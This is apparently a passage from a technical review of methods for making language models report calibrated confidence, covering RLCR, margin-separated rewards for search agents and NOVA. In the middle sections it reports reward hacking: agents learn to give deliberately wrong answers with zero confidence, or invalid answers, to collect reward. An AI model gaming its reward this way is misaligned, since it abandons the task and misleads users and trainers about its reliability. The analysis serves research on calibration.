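On 9 of 13 datasets, the filter raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that a judge model rated consistent, for example from 53.0% to 59.5% on ExpertQA. But it lowered that share from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA, both sets of financial questions. On these two datasets, the search often failed to return the correct passage, so the retrieval scores were a poor basis for a cutoff.

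The second stage predicts whether the answer is consistent with the passages. It uses attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. For each passage, the method divides the attention on that passage by the attention on all the input plus the answer so far, then averages this ratio over the answer's tokens. This gives one average for each passage and each part of the network that computes attention. Logistic regression turns these averages into a score from 0 to 1.

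The method detects inconsistent answers with an AUROC of up to 0.77, which the paper's summary wrongly describes as "a chance of up to 77%". That was the best result on test questions from the same datasets as the training questions. On other datasets, performance dropped by up to 16%. A version that also used attention to the question and the system prompt reached 0.82, but the researchers advise against it. It may have learned, for instance, that financial questions often lead to wrong answers, which doesn't show whether a particular answer follows its sources.

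The score that Geissler and colleagues call a confidence estimate isn't a calibrated probability, because they weighted the training data so that consistent and inconsistent answers counted equally. If 70% of a system's answers are consistent, a score of 0.5 from a classifier trained this way corresponds to a 70% chance of consistency. Soudani and colleagues' corrected uncertainty isn't a probability either. Before comparing either score with a threshold such as 0.75, a developer would have to check how often past answers with similar scores were right.

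## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Correcting a model's confidence from outside doesn't make the model itself less overconfident, but training can. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches a model to match the certainty of its wording to the consistency of its repeated answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Training on questions with known answers can teach a model to match its confidence to its accuracy instead.

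### A reward for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misjudged confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, considers what might be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

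reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score of that one answer.

| Answer | Confidence 0 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, so the average reward is

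p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, reporting 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, reporting 0.9 scores 0.27 and reporting 1 scores 0.20. A model that reports the true probability scores p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

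The reward needs both parts because, with the penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score, another standard measure, also favors honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. By the same kind of calculation, an honest model with less than a roughly 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward by giving an answer it knew was wrong. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not do this and performed only slightly worse than the Brier version.

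### What RLCR achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and averages over six other question sets. The classifier is a second 7B model that estimates whether the first model's answer is right.

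| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE / AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| The same with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the comparison with ordinary training overstates RLCR's advantage, because the ordinary model was never trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a stronger baseline. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, and on math problems it had the same ECE of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. Its main disadvantage is that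 it requires running a second model.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis, which more than halved the length of its replies.

The benefit of RLCR varies between models. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3 8B. Calibration also transferred only partly to unfamiliar questions, where ECE was still large at 0.21. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

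When calibration is averaged over a question set, a model can look well calibrated by accident. On CommonsenseQA, every method answered about 90% of questions correctly, so the ordinary model looked well calibrated simply because it was always highly confident.

Training for calibration can damage how a model reports its answers. In a variant for math, the researchers first gave the model 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis, then applied RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

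### Search agents that give up

Xuan and colleagues applied the same idea to search agents, whose overconfidence they had measured in their pilot study. They trained three small models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with a weight λ on the penalty:

reward = c − λ(q − c)²

With λ = 1, this is the RLCR reward, which gives 0 to both right and wrong answers when the stated confidence is zero. For Qwen2.5 3B on Natural Questions, this setting cut ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned reward without doing the task well.

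The published scores suggest that the agent did this by reporting only 0% or 100% confidence. An agent that does so has identical ECE and Brier scores, and here both were 0.091. The AUROC of 0.941 then implies that nearly all the right answers had 100% confidence. On this reading, the agent reported 100% confidence on about 31% of all questions (22% right and 9% wrong) and 0% on the other 69%, where almost all its answers were wrong.

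The low calibration error therefore came mostly from questions the agent expected to get wrong. When it claimed certainty, it was right only about 71% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 29 percentage points on the answers a user would rely on.

The reward formula helps explain why giving up was attractive. The average reward is q(2p − q), where q is the stated confidence and p is the chance of being right, so it is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Before training, the 3B agent got 34.3% of Natural Questions right and reported about 0.9 confidence. If those figures held for every question, answering would earn 0.9 × (0.686 − 0.9) = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

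Honest confidence would have earned more still, 0.343² = 0.12, but that is a small gain over giving up, and the gain is smaller for harder questions. An honest answer with a 0.2 chance of being right earns only 0.04, compared with 0.2 under ordinary training. An agent that lowers its confidence before its accuracy has improved may have little incentive to keep searching.

This incentive doesn't always cause collapse. The Qwen2.5 7B model that Damani and colleagues trained also started with confidence more than twice its accuracy on HotpotQA, yet it learned to answer better. Xuan and colleagues suggest that training is sensitive to the mix of questions because right and wrong answers score the same at zero confidence. An agent that searches can also fail in more ways, because it has to write good queries before it can answer.

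### A margin for right answers

The remedy that Xuan and colleagues propose, the margin-separated calibration reward, uses different formulas for right and wrong answers:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

A correct answer scores at least 1 and an incorrect one at most 0, whatever the confidence. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions.

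| Reward | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% / 0.528 | 61.1% / 0.363 | 45.7% / 0.452 |
| With penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% / 0.091 | 65.2% / 0.221 | 28.5% / 0.115 |
| With penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% / 0.307 | 67.7% / 0.281 | 44.2% / 0.274 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% / 0.303 | 69.3% / 0.238 | 45.5% / 0.272 |

The margin-separated reward kept or improved accuracy and reduced calibration error by a third or more in all three agents, though an error of 0.303 is still severe. With λ = 1, the 7B agent didn't collapse on these questions, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA Verified, which it had not trained on.

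Whether the new reward favors honest confidence depends on its two weights. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward changes with q at the rate

2β₁p(1 − q) − 2β₂(1 − p)q

Setting this to zero gives the most profitable confidence:

q = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]

This equals p for every uncertain answer only if β₁ = β₂. An agent with an even chance of being right does best by reporting 0.67 if β₁ is twice β₂, and 0.33 if β₂ is twice β₁. The preprint specifies only that both weights are above zero. If they were unequal, training on this reward would have led the agents to misstate their confidence.

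If both weights equal β, the formula still rewards honest confidence reports, but it is equivalent to the earlier reward. The two formulas combine into (1 + β)c − β(q − c)². Dividing by 1 + β gives the earlier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), and dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which answers score highest. For example, β = 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 1/3.

Any λ below 1 already ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the small differences between the last two rows of the table must come from a different effective λ, unequal weights or chance. The comparison supports giving correctness more weight than calibration, but it doesn't show that a separate formula is necessary.

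In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study schemes that score a model's confidence with one reward function when its answer is right and another when it is wrong. They warn that a poorly designed pair can encourage the model to answer incorrectly.

### Did the agents learn which answers to doubt?

Reducing every confidence figure can by itself lower calibration error. To check for this, Xuan and colleagues rescaled the ordinary agents' confidence with temperature scaling, a standard method, which reduced the 3B agent's ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500. But they set the strength of the correction in advance instead of fitting it to data, and a fitted correction could have lowered the error much further.

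AUROC is better evidence, because rescaling confidence doesn't affect it. The 3B agent's AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.600 to 0.699 with the margin-separated reward, so its confidence did get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Its ECE and Brier score were again identical, at 0.303, which suggests that most of its confidence figures were still close to 0% or 100%.

Calibration also improved in other settings. On SimpleQA Verified, the 3B agent's ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 with the old copy of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues report better calibration with live web search too, with accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary agents'. For an agent that runs code, training with the new reward lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024 problems.

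### Rules for unreliable passages

A reward based on outcomes leaves the model to discover for itself when to doubt a passage. NOVA, the training method that Liu and colleagues developed after their passage-noise experiment, teaches it explicit rules instead:

1. If the passages contradict one another, rely on memory, with the confidence the model would have without any passages.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, ignore them and answer as if they were absent.
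3. If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The model generated its own training examples. The researchers gave it HotpotQA questions, each with three passages, and sampled 16 replies per question. In every reply, the model had to judge each passage and the passages as a group, apply the rules, and then give an answer and a confidence level. Software filtered the replies in several steps. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

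| Replies kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All sampled replies | 96,000 |
| Answer, confidence and judgments in a readable format | 78,200 |
| Correct judgments of the passages | 35,255 |
| Reasoning that explicitly applies the rules | 28,790 |
| One reply per question, with the lowest Brier score | 4,895 |
| Questions for which all four models had a reply left | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of contradictory, consistent and unhelpful sets | 1,945 |

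The model was then trained to imitate these 1,945 replies, without reinforcement learning. This method did not require a stronger model to write the answers, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the misleading passages.

Choosing the reply with the lowest Brier score favors overconfident replies that happen to be right. Suppose a model gets a question right in 8 of 16 replies, so its calibrated confidence is 50%. A reply that states 50% confidence has a squared error of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. A right reply that states 100% confidence has an error of 0, so it is selected instead. Calibrated confidence gives the best Brier score when averaged over many answers, but this advantage is lost when only the best-scoring reply is kept.

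Despite this, NOVA improved calibration in all four models. The table gives ECE and AUROC averaged over four question sets with the generated passages. "Labels only" means training on the same questions, answers and confidence figures without the reasoning.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Labels only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.353 / 0.686 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
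| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.315 / 0.722 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.440 / 0.603 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen 7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.517 / 0.573 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of NOVA's average reduction in calibration error. But it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of the four models, whereas NOVA improved this in all four.

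Training on labels alone made calibration worse in both DeepSeek-trained models. Liu and colleagues conclude that NOVA works because it teaches models to reason about passages and not just to state confidence figures. That is plausible, but those two models normally reason at length, and training them on bare answers may have disrupted that reasoning. A better control would keep the step-by-step format and remove the rules.

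The gains were larger with real search results. With passages that Contriever retrieved from Wikipedia, ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.517 to 0.306 for Qwen2.5 7B. The result matters because the training passages were artificial, and real search errors don't fit as neatly into types.

Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points in three models but fell by about 5 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose calibration improved most. The paper's claim that NOVA doesn't sacrifice accuracy is therefore true for most of the models but not all.

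To test the rules separately, the researchers sorted the questions into three groups by how many helpful passages they had, then replaced the plain-prompt replies with NOVA's in one group at a time. ECE fell each time. This shows that NOVA helps in all three groups, but not that each rule is responsible, because the replacement replies came from a model trained on all three rules.

### When memory is out of date

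The rule for contradictory passages is the most doubtful of the three. It is correct in one special case. Suppose a model has 0.6 confidence that a library opened in 1912, and the only other possibility is 1921. If two equally reliable, independent sources each support a different date, their evidence cancels out, and the model should keep its 0.6 confidence in 1912.

If one source is better, the rule discards useful evidence. Say the source for 1912 is right 70% of the time and the source for 1921 is right 95% of the time. The odds on 1912 become

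(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.18

or a probability of 0.16. The model should switch to 1921 with 0.84 confidence, but the rule keeps it at 1912 with 0.6.

Facts that change are a more common problem. Suppose a user asks who a town's mayor is, and an old page names the mayor the model remembers while a recent page names a successor. The model was 0.9 confident when its training ended, and there is a 40% chance the office has changed hands since. Its remembered answer now has a probability of about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it follows the rule and reports 0.9, it is overconfident by 36 percentage points, even though one of the passages contained the right answer.

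Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's memory may be out of date and that one of the contradictory passages may be right. They defend the rule as a cautious way to calibrate confidence when a model can't determine which source is reliable, not as the best way to find the answer. They also cite the accuracy results, but their question sets consist largely of long-settled facts. The contradictory passages in the controlled tests were also deliberately false, which favors a model that gives them little weight.

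In the same study, models answering without passages were even more overconfident than models with real search results, so falling back on memory is not especially cautious. In the NOVA example about the alien from *The Simpsons*, the drop in confidence from 80% to 10% is what protected the reader, and a model can lower its confidence without preferring its own memory.

A fairer test would use questions whose answers changed after the model's training ended, with dated passages from before and after the change. A rule to compare dates and sources first, and to report both answers if the model still can't decide, would probably do better on this test.

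### From single answers to conversations

RLCR and NOVA train on single questions. The search agents take many steps, but their reward depends only on the final answer and the confidence attached to it. None of the three methods trains a model to adjust its confidence as a user objects or adds facts.

The RLCR reward does favor gathering information before answering, which would be useful in conversation. In the Portland example, the flight time had a 0.58 chance of being right before the user named a state and 0.9 afterward. A model that reported these probabilities as its confidence would receive an average reward of 0.58² = 0.34 by answering at once and 0.9² = 0.81 by asking first. Asking would be worthwhile as long as the penalty for an extra turn was below 0.47. With a reward for correctness alone, the penalty would have to be below 0.32.

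However, rewarding only the last answer would leave earlier confidence untrained. A model could report 0.9 before the user had named a state and receive no penalty, provided that it was right and honest at the end. Scoring every turn would fix that, but the model would then learn from the simulated user how much an objection should change its confidence, a weakness that MTCal shares.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model's confidence at intermediate points within a single solution, not across a conversation. The training rewards the model for being more confident in partial solutions that are more likely to lead to the right answer. As the weight on this reward rose tenfold, a 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 problems stayed between 48.2% and 50.0%, and its ECE stayed between 0.061 and 0.077. By contrast, changing the weight on a Brier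 penalty improved either accuracy or calibration but worsened the other.

A similar comparison could work between turns, because a model should usually be more confident when a conversation includes the decisive fact than when the same conversation lacks it. Like Kendall's tau, this comparison measures only order, so a model could rank the turns perfectly and still be overconfident at every one.

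### What developers ask of their models

The experiments above used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers of the leading models publish more detail about how they want their models to express uncertainty than about how they train them to do it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, ranks possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

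Like the margin-separated reward, OpenAI's ranking places every right answer above every wrong one. But a ranking doesn't determine when a model should answer. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 0.5 and no answer scores 0. If a hedged wrong answer scores -0.5, the model should offer a hedged answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a hedged wrong answer scores -0.1, the threshold is 17%. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, so two developers could follow it and train models that guess at very different rates.

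The release reports surveyed so far lack calibration metrics, so published tests show little about whether models meet these aims. Counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, like those in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, can show that a model guesses too readily, but not whether its stated confidence is calibrated.
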